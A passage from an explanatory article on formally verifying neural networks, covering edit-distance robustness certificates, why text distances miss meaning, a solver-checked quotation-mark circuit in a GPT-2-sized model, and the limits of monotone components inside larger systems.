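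A radius of one edit covers a missing or mistyped letter, but not "teh" for "the", which takes two edits. Extending the method to transformers is difficult partly because of attention and partly because a single typing error can change how the software splits a word into tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say the extension would require a Lipschitz constant for the splitting step.

### Why distance doesn't capture meaning

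Edit distance can be a poor measure of difference in meaning. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" are one character edit apart, but a classifier that judges whether a text calls a drug safe should give them different answers. A certificate that its answer stays the same under this edit would prove that it gets one of them wrong. "Patients can take this medicine without risk" means nearly the same as the first sentence but is dozens of edits away.

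Other distances have similar problems. Distances between the lists of numbers that represent tokens depend on what the model has learned, and two words with opposite meanings can have similar lists because they appear in similar sentences. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, which can compare sentences of different lengths but still compares lists of numbers. Some verifiers instead allow any word to be swapped for a listed synonym. This reflects meaning more closely, but someone has to write the synonym list, and whether two words are interchangeable depends on the sentence.

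It is harder still to guarantee that a language model never gives a harmful answer. The same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks, since a dose that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a child. No distance between texts separates these cases. Stability doesn't help if the original answer was already harmful. A bound on how much the next-token scores can change doesn't limit how much the whole answer can change. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small change can switch which one is chosen, and that can lead to a completely different continuation.

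### A small circuit that a solver can check

A narrower goal is to prove something about how a model performs one simple task. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular task, in this case choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark.

Attention is hard for solvers to handle because it multiplies variables by each other. Somani therefore trained a language model the size of GPT-2 (2019) with attention weights and activations that are easier to encode, then removed all 25 layer normalizations through further training, with little loss of accuracy. Finally, Somani replaced the relevant attention heads (the parts of a layer that each compute their own weighted average) with short programs that select tokens by identity and position, and retrained only the weights attached to those programs.

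The final circuit has three connections. They lead from the token lists through one ordinary layer and one program to the scores for the two quotation marks. For a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the solver proved four things in 67 seconds:

- The circuit chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program on every prompt.
- Changes to irrelevant content, within the listed prompts, don't affect the choice.
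- Every connection is necessary, because removing any one of them gives wrong answers on 640 prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's last internal list changes by up to 0.01.

Simply running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts could establish the first property. The fourth covers infinitely many changes to numbers inside the model, but not changes to the text. Its proof divides a gap between scores by a slope, much like the certificates for Lipschitz-bounded networks.

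Somani states that the proofs don't cover the original model, prompts outside the list, or the choice among all possible next tokens. The solver found a counterexample outside the list. For the very similar task of choosing between square and curly closing brackets, Somani verified a circuit only in a model with about 8,000 parameters. In the GPT-2-sized model, the only bracket circuit that got every new test prompt right kept all 144 attention heads. Somani leaves building a smaller one with programs to future work.

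### One constrained part in a larger system

A developer can also leave the large model unconstrained and build the guarantee into a smaller network that uses its output. The chest X-ray models described earlier worked like this, with a monotone network on top of image features from an ordinary one. Such a system computes

score = h(x, u(t)),

where t is a text or image, u is the large model, and h is monotone in the other inputs x. The guarantee is that the score never falls when x rises and u(t) stays the same.

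Suppose a lender uses income as x and a language model's summary of the application letter as u(t). If the letter mentions the applicant's income, a higher income changes both x and t. The new summary may lower the score, even though h is monotone.

The guarantee is weaker still if the monotone input comes from the large model. Suppose a language model rates the severity of safety reports, and a monotone network turns the ratings into priorities. If the model gives a minor fault a 7 and a serious one a 6, the network will never put the serious fault first when everything else is equal. A convex cost model has the same limitation. A solver can use it to find the cheapest plan for the given conditions, but if a language model extracted the wrong deadline from a contract, the plan will be optimized for that deadline instead of the real one.

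The large model can also bypass the constrained part. When Somani first installed the programs and retrained the whole model, it produced the right quotation marks, but removing the programs didn't change its output. Even before retraining, the model could use another route to get the right answer on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts without the two attention heads. Freezing all the other weights kept training from creating a new bypass, but the existing route remained.
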